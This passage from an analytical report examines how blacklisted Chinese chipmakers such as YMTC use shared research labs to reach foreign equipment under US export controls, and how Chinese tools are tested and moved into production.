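**The lab sells test results.** The chipmaker sends wafers to the lab, whose staff measure them and return a report. The lab bought, received and uses the measuring machine, so the chipmaker isn't a party to the machine's sale. This is lawful if the lab really wanted the machine for its own work. The report would normally fall outside US jurisdiction because it is new information about a Chinese wafer, unless the lab copied protected technical material from the machine's maker into it. The arrangement could be unlawful if the chipmaker chose the machine, paid the lab back for it and was the only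 customer, because the lab would then look like a front.

US policy on cloud computing is a useful comparison for lab services. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations didn't cover supplying computing power as a service, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent time on chips that they couldn't import. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The restriction doesn't cover time on a measuring machine. Since BIS needed a new rule to restrict rented computing, the older rules probably don't cover selling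 results from a lab machine either.

With advanced chips, even selling results is legally doubtful. BIS requires a licence for items used in developing or producing chips "destined to" a facility where advanced production takes place. The heading of that provision implies that the machine must be at the facility, but its literal wording could also cover a machine in a lab that measures wafers on their way to an advanced fab. A supplier that knows whose wafers the lab will measure would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

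**The chipmaker's engineers run the machine at the lab.** Even for older chips, it is unclear whether this makes the chipmaker the end-user. BIS defines an end-user as a party that both receives and uses the item, and here the lab received the machine but the chipmaker uses it. A lawyer for the lab would argue that the chipmaker is not the end-user because it never received the machine. BIS could reply that a company with day-to-day control of a machine has effectively received it. The question can also arise long after the sale, because US rules treat a change of end-user within one country as a transfer that may need its own licence.

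Sharing a machine's manual could be a bigger legal problem than sharing the machine, because a typical Entity List entry covers software and technical know-how as well as equipment. If the lab gives visiting engineers the supplier's unpublished instructions or service software, it transfers US technology to a blacklisted firm and needs a licence, even if the machine never changes hands. One supervised afternoon on the machine is not very different from buying a result from the lab, but a chipmaker with a permanent team there that controls the booking calendar is much closer to having its own machine. The regulations don't set a number of hours that separates the two.

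Nikkei Asia's report doesn't specify whether YMTC's engineers in Wuhan operate the lab's machines themselves or hand over wafers for the lab to process.

**If the lab moves the machine to the chipmaker's factory**, this is diversion unless BIS has licensed the move. The chipmaker both receives and uses the machine. Calling the move a loan, a lease or a joint research project makes no difference. The American supplier is also liable if it knew of the plan when it shipped the machine. If the lab deceived the supplier, responsibility falls mainly on the lab and the chipmaker.

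### The labs that BIS has listed

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave 16 organisations a Footnote 5 designation. Nine were new to the Entity List, and six of the 16 were research bodies or innovation centres. A month later, the bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added two optics institutes without Footnote 5.

| Organisation | Decision | Reason BIS gave | Footnote 5 |
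|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Microelectronics | Added, December 2024 | Supports advanced chips and military modernisation, and works with listed organisations | Yes |
| Zhangjiang Laboratory | Added, December 2024 | Aids chipmaking for military use and takes part in developing or producing advanced chips | Yes |
| Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center | Added, December 2024 | Same as Zhangjiang Laboratory | Yes |
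| Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center | Added, December 2024 | Acquired or tried to acquire US tools or components that risk supporting advanced production at listed organisations' fabs | Yes |
| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | Added, December 2024 | Same as the Northern centre | Yes |
| Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center | Existing entry changed, December 2024 | To limit its access to foreign-made items that could support advanced chips | Yes |
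| Changchun and Shanghai optics institutes | Added, January 2025 | Acquired or tried to acquire US items in support of military modernisation | No |

BIS came closest to officially describing the workaround when it explained why it had listed the Northern centre and SMIC's research subsidiary. It alleged that organisations outside the list were obtaining American tools that could help fabs on it. It didn't name the tools or the fabs, or distinguish successful purchases from attempts. It alleged a risk that the purchases would support production at listed fabs, but not that any tool had reached one.

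SMIC's research subsidiary stayed off the list for four years after BIS listed its parent. Under BIS's advice, it was a legally distinct company during that time, although SMIC controlled it. An exporter could easily have taken its absence from the list to mean that a sale was safe.

BIS gave its January 2025 reason for seven organisations together, without specifying which organisation did what. The activities it mentioned include hypersonic weapons and software for modelling weapons damage, but not lithography or advanced chips. The notice is evidence that the US government connects the optics institutes with military work, but not that they were obtaining tools for chipmakers.

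The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a much more direct allegation in September 2025, when it listed GMC Semiconductor Technology in Wuxi and Jicun Semiconductor Technology in Shanghai. According to the notice, they had acquired American chipmaking equipment for two blacklisted SMIC companies without the required licence. This is like moving the machine to the factory in the thought experiment, except that the intermediaries bought the equipment for SMIC from the start. BIS has not published an allegation this specific against any of the labs in the table, though it may have stronger evidence than it has published.

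None of the three notices names Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs, JFS, Yongjiang Laboratory or CHIPX. BIS can add a name at any time, so a supplier has to check the current list before each shipment.

### What Footnote 5 adds

Footnote 5 covers some foreign-made tools that suppliers can still send to an ordinary listed organisation without a US licence. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the supplier has its headquarters and where it ships from. A Dutch company that ships from the Netherlands doesn't need a US licence, because Dutch controls apply instead. If the same company ships from a warehouse in Singapore, it needs a US licence for a short list of machines. A Singaporean company shipping from Singapore needs one for a much longer list.

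That longer list also applies to many transfers inside China. If an unlisted Chinese lab passes a Japanese-made machine to SMIC, which has a Footnote 5 designation, the lab may need a US licence even if the machine has never been in the United States. BIS didn't give YMTC that designation in December 2024, so the rule didn't apply to similar transfers to YMTC at that time.

BIS presumes it will deny any licence application to supply the five research bodies it added to the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation in December 2024. In the same notice, BIS gave Footnote 5 status to Wuhan Xinxin, a contract chipmaker then controlled by YMTC, because it saw a risk that the firm would move into advanced chips. But suppliers can still send Xinxin some less advanced equipment under a licence exception. Xinxin thus kept access to equipment that the labs lost, presumably because BIS thought its existing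 production was mostly harmless.

### Majority ownership and allied controls

The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended in November 2025, would have closed the gap that left SMIC's research subsidiary outside its parent's listing. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, counts indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of several listed organisations towards the 50 per cent threshold. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension to the trade truce. The rule's return may therefore depend more on trade negotiations than on what the labs do.

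Many state labs would fall outside the rule even if it were in force. A provincial government isn't on the Entity List, so a lab it owns wouldn't count as listed through its owner. A blacklisted toolmaker could hold 30 per cent of the same lab without changing that, as long as listed organisations together owned less than half of it. The rule would have more effect on companies majority-owned by a listed institute, such as a spin-off from the Institute of Microelectronics.

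These calculations don't matter for a company listed by name. YMTC's sale of shares in Xinxin would take its holding below the threshold, but Xinxin stays listed because it has its own entry.

The main Dutch and Japanese equipment controls cover specified types of machine, and a supplier needs a licence whether the Chinese customer is a blacklisted fab or a university. The Dutch government began with advanced DUV scanners in 2023 and added more measuring and inspection machines in April 2025. An unlisted lab may still find it easier to convince Dutch or Japanese officials that it wants a machine for research. If these controls don't cover a machine, a Dutch or Japanese company can often sell it freely to a lab, and sometimes to a blacklisted firm as well, if it has little enough American content.

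Europe is also tightening research security. Mathieu Duchatel of Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, told Nikkei Asia in early 2025 that the EU used to leave the issue to its member states but had put it at the top of its agenda in 2024. He expected policies aimed at "problematic" organisations in research partnerships.

If the US Congress passed the MATCH Act, its country-wide ban on ASML's sales and servicing would remove the lab's advantage for those machines, because the ban would apply to every Chinese organisation.

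### Should BIS list more labs?

China's commerce ministry objected to the December 2024 package on the day BIS announced it, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between China and third countries. The last complaint has some merit, because under Footnote 5 a Singaporean company can need US permission to ship its own machine from Singapore to a lab in Shanghai. The exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan soften this in practice, but by granting them the US also conceded that it would rather have those governments' cooperation than overrule them.

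Listing a research institute also raises a fairness problem, because the licence requirement covers the whole organisation. A group working on medical sensors has as much trouble buying a pump as one working on advanced transistors.

The case for listing a shared lab is that it can serve many blacklisted firms. If BIS restricts one chipmaker, the others still have their suppliers, but restricting a lab with a good foreign measuring machine affects every firm that uses it. The lab keeps the machine but loses access to new equipment and to the American parts and software that keep the old equipment useful. A listing may also push the lab to switch to Chinese machines sooner than it would have liked, which would give Chinese toolmakers a customer with few alternatives.

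Suppliers have already become cautious about labs that BIS hasn't listed. An unnamed executive at a European maker of measuring equipment told Nikkei Asia that the company had been "very careful" about exports to Chinese universities and research institutes, and might need a licence for almost everything. This is only one company's account, but the caution makes sense because a supplier that misjudges a lab risks its business with America, while a single research machine brings in little revenue. Some labs probably can't obtain everything the law allows them to buy.

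Duchatel doubts that restrictions of this kind will hold. He expects China to find ways around international rules, including by establishing more research institutes. In principle, China can create institutes much faster than BIS can blacklist them, because officials can register one in weeks, while BIS has to gather facts, get several departments to vote and publish a notice.

A pilot line is much harder to duplicate than a legal entity. A new institute needs a cleanroom, trained staff and dozens of machines, and assembling these takes years and is difficult to hide from suppliers. Putting an existing line under a new name would be quicker. BIS can partly counter this because its rules let it list addresses with a high risk of diversion as well as organisations. Any organisation using a listed address then needs a licence, and a working chip line is hard to move to a different address.

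BIS also has an intermediate step, the Unverified List, for organisations whose use of American goods it cannot confirm. According to Nikkei Asia, dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes have been on it. To be removed, an organisation normally has to pass an inspection, which American officials can't carry out in China without Beijing's cooperation. If the Chinese government keeps blocking the visit, BIS can move the organisation to the Entity List even if it has done nothing wrong.

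## Testing Chinese-made machines and materials on a working line

A toolmaker can build an etching machine in its own workshop and measure how fast and how evenly it etches, but it can't find out whether the wafers will still yield good chips several hundred steps later. Even if an etched surface looks clean, the next film may peel off it in another company's furnace. A trace of metal in an etched hole may go unnoticed until tests show that the finished chip leaks current. The toolmaker doesn't own all the machines for the other steps, so it needs to test on someone else's production line.

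Chipmakers have good reason to refuse. Over 500 steps, a loss of 0.1 per cent at each step leaves about 61 per cent of the wafers, while a loss of 0.01 per cent leaves about 95 per cent. Suppose a factory running at 95 per cent tries a new etcher that loses 0.5 per cent of wafers on each pass. If the factory uses it for one step, survival drops by about half a percentage point, which is easy to miss. If it uses the same model for 30 steps, survival drops to 82 per cent. (Most real defects kill single chips and not whole wafers, but the sum works the same way.)

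A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, says in Reuters' *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* (2025) that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 export restrictions.

### From the workshop to the first order

Toolmakers divide up the process in different ways, but a new machine generally goes through these stages:

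| Stage | What the toolmaker has to show | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at the maker | The machine meets its specification | The toolmaker |
| Single-step test | It does its own step well on realistic patterns | A lab with good measuring machines, or a factory |
| Side-by-side comparison | It matches a foreign machine on wafers from one batch | A lab or factory that owns the foreign machine |
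| Full-process wafers | The finished chips work | A complete pilot line for that kind of chip, or a factory |
| Long reliability run | It performs for months at full load | A factory, and a pilot line only in part |
| First purchase | A customer accepts it and pays | A factory |

Skyverse, a Shenzhen company that makes inspection and measuring machines, described how it develops and tests them in *审核问询函的回复* (2025), a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about a planned share sale. It first builds a prototype, Alpha, and checks its performance, software and automation. When these reach their targets, engineers make the prototype more reliable and begin testing it on sample wafers from customers. The next version, Beta, goes onto a production line for process and stability tests. Skyverse calls advanced production lines the core resource for Chinese toolmakers at this stage.

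Toolmakers struggle to get even sample wafers. A patterned wafer from an advanced fab contains much of the fab's know-how, so the toolmakers' customers control who uses it, when and where. It also has to travel in controlled air, and vibration or static can damage it. Skyverse gives these difficulties as one reason for building a second base in Shanghai, near many of its customers. A shared lab with its own line can make test wafers that contain no customer's secrets and let several toolmakers use them, a benefit unrelated to export law.

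Passing the maker's own tests doesn't prove much about how a machine will perform in chip production. ACM Research shipped a new machine for depositing an insulating film after the machine met its specification in the company's lab in Lingang, Shanghai, according to *ACM Research Ships First Three-Station PECVD SiCN Tool*, a summary of the announcement on the investment website Rallies. That result covers only the film, so the customer still has to find out how the film behaves in a finished product.

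A lab can run a single-step test without a complete production line. Engineers put patterned wafers through the new machine and then measure the wafers. For an etcher, they check the depth and slope of the holes across the wafer, the damage to the mask and the number of stray particles.

To compare a new machine with a foreign one, a lab splits a batch of wafers, usually 25, and runs half through each machine. Every other step is identical, so any consistent difference comes from the machine. A China-based chip executive told Nikkei Asia that some Chinese labs sell this kind of benchmarking for both equipment and materials, and that teams sometimes use it to prove that a product works before investing heavily in it.

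Full-process wafers take much longer. An advanced recipe runs for about three months, so a toolmaker that needs four attempts to get the finished chips right spends about a year. The line must also make the kind of chip the tool is meant for. A toolmaker can't use a power-chip line to test whether its etcher will drill straight holes through the hundreds of layers in a modern memory chip.

Labs can't test reliability well, mainly because they run too few wafers. The bad etcher in the earlier example, which loses one wafer in 200, would get through a batch of 25 without a loss about 88 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine loses no more than 0.01 per cent of wafers, engineers need roughly 30,000 passes without a loss. A pilot line that finishes 2,500 wafers a month and uses the machine once on each would need a year. A factory running it at 40 wafers an hour,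 80 per cent of the time, would need about six weeks. Engineers also watch particle counts and slow drift, which expose many faults sooner. A lab can cycle blank wafers through the machine day and night, but blank wafers won't reveal faults that depend on the chip's pattern.

The last, commercial stage can be slow. Piotech says customers take about a year on average to accept one of its deposition machines, which cost more than 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) each. By September 2024, Skyverse had six families of machine in volume use and three more on trial with customers. Those three included bright-field inspection machines, which look for tiny defects in the circuit pattern and are the largest category in Skyverse's field. By Skyverse's figures, the types of machine it still had on trial made up about 37 per cent of the world market for inspection and measuring machines, against 30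 per cent for the types it had in volume use. The company could evidently build machines for much of its market before it could prove that they worked in production. It asked to keep the progress and acceptance results for each family out of the published reply, so outsiders can't compare trial sites or durations.

Materials go through similar tests, but passing once proves less for a chemical than for a machine, because the supplier has to deliver the same quality in every batch. A bad batch can ruin wafers worth far more than the chemical itself. In 2019 TSMC said that one defective delivery of photoresist would cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. A lab can compare a Chinese resist with a Japanese one on a few split batches of wafers, but it can't guarantee the quality of later deliveries.

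China's chip equipment industry relied on general manufacturing standards until November 2026, when it got its first quality management standard for equipment and components, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026). Naura led the work on the new standard. A standard of this kind covers how a company controls its production, so a fab will probably still want to repeat a lab's performance tests on its own recipe.

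### Who lends a line

JFS Laboratory in Wuhan works on the early stages, testing Chinese etching and laser-cutting machines. Laser cutting separates a finished wafer into chips. Silicon carbide, one of the lab's specialities, is nearly as hard as diamond, and makers of power chips struggle to cut it cleanly, so the lab is a sensible place to test laser cutters. But success there is weak evidence of how well an etcher would perform on advanced silicon. Nikkei Asia gives no team names, test durations or results.

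PMISH, the blacklisted Shanghai maker of measuring machines, may have found a more useful partner in Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs, where it owns a stake or at least takes part in projects. PMISH competes with the US company KLA, and its machines are easier to test than an etcher because measuring a wafer normally leaves it unchanged. Engineers can measure a wafer on a KLA machine, measure it again on the Chinese one, compare the readings and send the wafer on to the next step. Regular access to a 12-inch line would give PMISH realistic wafers for these comparisons. It's a reasonable guess that the company tests its own machines at the lab, but its description of its projects there doesn't mention this.

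JHICC, also known as Fujian Jinhua, is the best example of a whole factory turned into a test site. BIS blacklisted the memory company in 2018, while it was still preparing for volume production. Nikkei Asia, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2026 that JHICC had become a key base where Chinese companies test new equipment and materials on a viable production line. A factory with machines and few customers has little to lose by letting outsiders experiment. This arrangement may not last, because more customers would leave less time for experiments. Nikkei Asia calls JHICC a "former" memory maker, but *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs analysis that draws on industry sources, lists it among the Chinese memory companies that will increase production in 2026.

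JHICC is also on the Entity List, so it has no obvious advantage over its users in buying foreign equipment. So for testing Chinese machines, having a complete line with spare capacity may matter more than staying off the list. Being unlisted helps a lab most when a test needs a recent foreign machine as a benchmark, or foreign parts to keep an old one running.

Huawei's network has a more private arrangement, in which the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier tests its machines at PengXinWei, a Shenzhen chipmaker that is also blacklisted, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. Nikkei Asia describes PengXinWei as a key base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production. SiCarrier claims to have machines in production or on trial at most of China's advanced fabs, but *Innovation under Pressure* considers its scale, revenue and customer base unverified. The same analysis expected PengXinWei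 to struggle into 2026 to get anywhere near commercial yields at 14 nm. That limits PengXinWei's value as a test site, because engineers have trouble telling whether a new machine is to blame for lost chips when the line already loses many for other reasons.

### How many machines in Chinese fabs are Chinese

The widely quoted rise in the Chinese-made share of equipment, from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025, is based on the number of machines, so a cheap cleaning machine counts as much as a scanner. Chinese machines made up only about 23 per cent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on equipment that year, according to the Chinese analysts JiWei, whom the Korean newspaper ETNews cites in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026).

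The 35 per cent probably covers only machines installed during 2025, although ETNews takes it to mean all the machines in Chinese fabs. ETNews's reading is hard to believe, because if new purchases added a fifth to the total in 2025, about 85 per cent of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the overall share by ten points. The wording of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) also fits the 2025 reading. If that reading is right, the average Chinese machine cost about 55 per cent as much as the average foreign one. Part of the difference could be lower prices for similar machines, and part is surely that Chinese companies sell the simpler types.

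The shares vary widely by step. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) estimates the Chinese share of China's own market. Dohmen and Feldgoise's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates the Chinese share of the world market. The last column gives competing figures from CSIS and from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm citing the news outlet Anue.

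| Type of machine | Chinese share in China, 2025 (Yole Group) | Chinese share worldwide, 2025 (Dohmen and Feldgoise) | Other estimates for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Over 30%, including thinning | 12.6% | |
| Etching and cleaning | Over 30% | 10.2% | 40% for etching (CSIS) |
| Deposition | Over 30% | 9.8% | 40% for thin films (CSIS) |
| Ion implantation | About 12% | | |
| Resist processing | About 12% | | |
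| Measurement and inspection | About 12% | | 25% (TrendForce) |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 0.2% | 18% (TrendForce) |

The sources rank the equipment categories in the same order but disagree on the figures for the weak ones. TrendForce's 18 per cent for lithography is hard to reconcile with a world share of 0.2 per cent for Chinese makers, because China is one of the largest buyers of scanners. TrendForce may be counting machines, including the simple ones that chip packagers use, while the world share presumably measures sales by value. Analysts cited by Reuters estimate that China is roughly 50 per cent self-sufficient in cleaning and photoresist removal. Yole Group's 12 per cent for resist processing probably refers to the harder job of coating and developing the resist, so the two estimates don't conflict.

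Chinese toolmakers are weak in measurement as well as lithography, which makes other Chinese tools harder to test. A lab needs a reliable measuring machine to judge a Chinese etcher properly, and the best measuring machines are still foreign.

Chinese machines sometimes have a much larger share in individual factories than they do on average. Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production, according to CSIS. TrendForce reports that Piotech's share of one common type of deposition machine on YMTC's 3D memory lines rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Factories don't normally use a machine for that much of a production step while they are still unsure about it, so these shares are better evidence of successful verification than any lab's announcement.

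### Factories that have to buy local

The labs may not matter much if factories are buying and testing Chinese machines themselves. This is a serious objection because the government now leaves many factories little choice but to buy them. Officials require chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment for new capacity will be Chinese, three unnamed people told Reuters. Companies have to prove it through their purchasing tenders when they seek approval to build or expand, and officials usually reject applications that fall short. One of the three said the eventual aim is 100 per cent.

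The government hasn't published the rule, which *Innovation under Pressure* describes as unofficial guidance, probably unwritten, and aimed mainly at older chips. The paper also reports that local officials, toolmakers and fabs now have joint bodies for placing Chinese machines in factories. Its account of the 50 per cent threshold closely resembles the one in Reuters, so it may not be independent confirmation. It isn't clear whether officials apply the threshold to the number of machines or to spending. Chinese machines account for 23 per cent of spending, so a quota by value would be much harder to meet than one by number.

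YMTC plans to buy as much as 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). *Innovation under Pressure* reports that YMTC already has an advanced memory line that is fully Chinese. That claim is hard to reconcile with the later 70 per cent target and with the headline finding of *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) that advanced flash memory still depends on foreign machines. If such a line exists, it is probably a trial line and not yet a model for YMTC's volume production.

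Large toolmakers have benefited most from the factories' greater willingness to use Chinese machines. *Innovation under Pressure* calls YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT "critical incubators" for Chinese tools. When American suppliers had to leave, AMEC and Naura took over production work that they would otherwise have waited years for, and could improve their machines from experience instead of copying foreign ones. By the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in customers' factories. Reuters reports that Naura has also developed replacements for worn wafer-holding parts in Lam Research etchers, which Lam can no longer service. Such parts are tested inside a foreign machine on a working line.

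Toolmakers usually complete small-batch verification before they deliver machines in large numbers. In 2024 and 2025 Piotech delivered many machines for advanced processes before completing this step, because certain customers needed them urgently, and finished the tests in the customers' factories. The extra work helped push its gross margin down from about 42 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, before it recovered to 33 per cent over the first nine months. A toolmaker with Piotech's customers and cash can afford this, but a start-up with one prototype probably can't, and a fab has less reason to let it finish testing on site.

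Factories probably do most of the testing that matters for established makers of etching and deposition machines. Labs remain useful to newcomers, materials suppliers, and anyone who needs a neutral comparison before approaching a customer. They can also screen out bad machines before a factory wastes wafers on them.

Chinese machines and materials are hardest to test on advanced logic lines. Officials relax the 50 per cent rule for these lines because Chinese equipment isn't fully available, according to Reuters, so chipmakers are under less pressure to try it there. SMIC also has more demand for its 7 nm chips than it can meet, and every trial takes up capacity it could sell. Even so, two sources told Reuters in December 2025 that Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line after using them successfully at 14 nm. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) still identifies the lack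 of close, continuous feedback from fabs as the critical barrier to proving Chinese machines at advanced nodes. A lab that processes a few hundred wafers a month can send SMIC a better prototype, but SMIC's engineers still have to run it in production and tell the toolmaker what went wrong.

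## Developing new chips on a lab's line

Unlike a toolmaker testing a new etcher, a chipmaker testing a new design wants to use machines its engineers already trust, so that when a trial chip fails they can look for the fault in the chip. Most chipmakers do this work in their own factories. An outside line is worth the trouble if the factory's machines are busy with customer orders, or if the lab has a machine that the chipmaker lacks or can no longer get serviced.

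### From test patterns to trial wafers

Engineers usually start by printing test structures, simple patterns that each test one thing, rather than the whole chip. A chain of a million contacts wired end to end conducts only if every contact is good. No current should flow between two interlocking metal combs, so any current means that two lines have touched. Hundreds of these patterns fit on a wafer, many of them in the narrow strips where a saw will later separate the chips.

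If a chip has a billion contacts and no spare circuits, the failure rate per contact must be about one in 10 billion for nine chips in ten to have no bad contact, because (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) to the power of 10⁹ is roughly 0.90. Engineers can test a billion contacts at once on a wafer with 1,000 chains of a million contacts each. About 30 such wafers without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than required, and even a small pilot line can process 30 wafers.

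A short loop is a partial recipe that contains only the new steps and the few they depend on. Flash memory makers deposit a tall stack of alternating films and etch narrow holes through all of them, and a memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer. To test a taller stack, for example, engineers can deposit the films, etch the holes, cut the wafer open and look at the holes under an electron microscope, without making a working memory. If a 500-step recipe takes 90 days, a 50-step loop takes nine days at the same pace. The team can try ten versions one after another in the time it takes to finish one complete wafer.

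Short loops are easier on a line that already has a standard recipe, since outsiders can replace a few steps and keep the rest. By 2022, Zhejiang University had built a public 12-inch research line with a full process for CMOS, the standard technology for logic chips (interview in 张, 2022, *12 英寸 CMOS 成套工艺公共研发平台建成,助力高校研究所成果实现产业化*).

Engineers run full trial wafers last because they are slow and expensive to make. They usually process some wafers in a batch slightly differently at the steps they are unsure about. For flash memory, they also write and erase the finished cells thousands of times, and heat them to see how long they keep their data. If the chips pass, the chipmaker has a recipe, a set of masks and a test programme to take back to its own factory.

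### Moving the recipe to a factory

Some of what a lab develops transfers to a factory almost unchanged. The factory can use the same circuit layout, order of steps, materials and targets, such as a hole 100 nm wide. It also benefits from the lab's failures. If the lab has found that a cleaning fluid weakens the next film, the factory doesn't have to ruin its own wafers to find out.

Machine settings transfer badly because they are specific to one chamber. A target specifies the width of the hole, while the settings are the gas flows, power, temperature and time that produce it in that chamber. Two chambers of the same model differ a little, and machines from two companies may need different gases, so the factory has to find new settings for its own etchers, furnaces and polishers. It may also need new masks, because engineers distort the pattern on a mask to cancel the blurring from a specific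 scanner and resist.

A pilot line can also hide alignment problems because it has so few machines. If it has one scanner, the same lens prints every critical layer, and the lens's small distortions line up from layer to layer. A factory with ten scanners may print consecutive layers on different machines, whose distortions don't match. For its NXT:1980Di, an advanced DUV scanner, ASML specifies alignment errors of up to 1.6 nm between layers printed on the same machine and 2.5 nm between layers printed on different machines. A design that tolerates up to 2 nm of error could therefore work at the lab but fail in the factory.

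Intel dealt with such differences by having its factories match the development line's machines, chemicals and settings, a policy it called Copy Exactly. A blacklisted chipmaker can't easily match a lab whose main attraction is better foreign equipment. In YMTC's fourth factory, where most of the machines may be Chinese, a recipe tuned on a new American etcher would need a lot of rework. The lab's foreign machines are more useful if YMTC's older factories have the same models, or if the team only wants to know whether a design can work at all.

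Moving a chipmaking process between plants is hard even inside one company. When SMIC copied its 7 nm-class process from Shanghai to its Beijing plants, Liang Mong-Song, one of its two chief executives, served as the top technical adviser, three people told Nikkei Asia.

Wuhan's local government is trying to make joint tuning easier by moving suppliers closer. Its "Wutong Tree Plan" aims to gather equipment makers, materials makers and chip designers within 4.5 kilometres of the city's leading memory company, evidently YMTC. Engineers could then meet to adjust a process without flying. By early November, 14 of the first 17 projects, including the toolmaker AMEC's, had registered local subsidiaries and ten had chosen sites, according to Hubei Daily's *走进芯片“无人区” 光谷长出“梧桐树”* (2026). The suppliers expect to start operating in about a year.

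### YMTC and Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs

YMTC is the most important reported case of a blacklisted chipmaker using an outside line. Unnamed sources told Nikkei Asia that its engineers verify new designs at Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs before mass production, and that they use the lab for its 12-inch line and its better access to foreign equipment and services.

If the sources are right, YMTC uses the lab as a regular stage of development, but they don't show how much YMTC depends on it. The article doesn't identify any chips or machines, or give dates or wafer numbers. It also doesn't report whether any design that passed at the lab went on sale, or whether YMTC could have tested the same design at its own facilities.

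Flash memory is a promising product for this arrangement. Its makers raise capacity mainly by adding layers, which depends more on etching and deposition than on printing finer lines, so the lack of EUV scanners hurts them much less than it hurts processor makers. With access to one good foreign etcher at a lab, a flash maker could answer a question that matters to the whole product.

But "verify" could mean several things, depending on what the line can do. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two, a design it calls Xtacking. 虎嗅网's *长江存储科创板IPO拟募资330亿，武汉芯片产业二十年布局迎来兑现* (2026) credits this design with making the chips smaller and faster. A lab could therefore help by processing either wafer, bonding the pair, or doing all of it.

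The lab may be mainly a bonding and packaging site. Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs is probably the English name of Jiangcheng Laboratory (江城实验室), which is also in Wuhan and has a 12-inch line. Their fields of work match closely. PMISH, a stakeholder in Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs, works on packaging for computing and storage, special sensors and optoelectronic integration. Jiangcheng's spin-off company, Xingchen, offers packaging for AI processors, chips that combine sensing with memory, and optoelectronic integration. This evidence is circumstantial, since two state labs in one city could have similar interests.

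If they are the same lab, Nikkei Asia's claim becomes narrower and more believable. Yicai's *江城实验室* (2026) describes wafers passing through dozens of steps on the lab's packaging line. A flash chip needs many hundreds of steps, so this line couldn't make one from a bare wafer, but it could test how well two finished wafers bond. Some know-how may also flow from YMTC to the lab, since Hubei Daily reports that Wuhan's packaging industry relies on the leading memory company's bonding process.

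Construction of the packaging line began in 2024 and took nine months, so it can't have opened before about the autumn of that year. By the start of 2025, *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, from the teardown company TechInsights, had reported an advanced new YMTC chip inside a retail drive, the ZhiTai TiPro9000. The packaging line would have come too late to do much for a chip already on sale. An earlier line at the lab could have helped, but the teardown can't show where YMTC tested the design. TechPowerUp, citing TechInsights, gives the new generation 294 layers, 232 of them active, and a density of 19.8 gigabits per square millimetre, comparable with current chips from SK Hynix of South Korea.

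YMTC seems to have introduced the latest version of Xtacking cautiously. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* found that an early product using it had about 70 fewer layers than the company's previous 232-layer chip. Engineers often try a new process on an easier product first, though YMTC may also have used fewer layers because it had lost American etching equipment or support.

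The lab isn't a meaningful source of extra output for YMTC. The company's two existing factories could process 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and it planned to add 65,000 in 2025, according to TrendForce, which cites Reuters. A pilot line finishing 2,500 wafers a month would add less than 2 per cent to the 2024 capacity.

YMTC also has its own trial line. Notebookcheck's *YMTC builds homegrown NAND production line to sidestep U.S. sanctions* described a planned line with only Chinese equipment, and 虎嗅网 dates its launch to the second half of 2025. That supports the view that the "fully Chinese" YMTC line in earlier reports was for trials. Recipes from this line should transfer better to a new factory with mostly Chinese machines than recipes from a lab with foreign machines. YMTC could still use the lab to find out how much performance it loses with Chinese machines.

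Xinxin, the contract chipmaker that YMTC then controlled, also wanted its own packaging capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory*, citing DigiTimes, reports that the company invited bids for equipment to assemble high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor. The reported tender suggests that a shared packaging line didn't meet all the group's needs, or that Xinxin didn't want to depend on one.

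YMTC's ownership makes its access to a Hubei lab unsurprising. Two Hubei state investors own 26.54 and 25.35 per cent of the company, according to 东方财富网's *长存控股冲刺IPO 一图起底29家发行前股东* (2026), which draws on the August prospectus. Together they hold a majority, though YMTC says in its filing that it has no controlling shareholder (Ma, 2026, *Chipmaker YMTC seeks Shanghai float*). Hubei officials therefore have a financial interest in YMTC's success and a lab that can assist it. This makes Nikkei Asia's account more plausible, but that account still depends on the unnamed sources.

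### Huawei's lines and engineers

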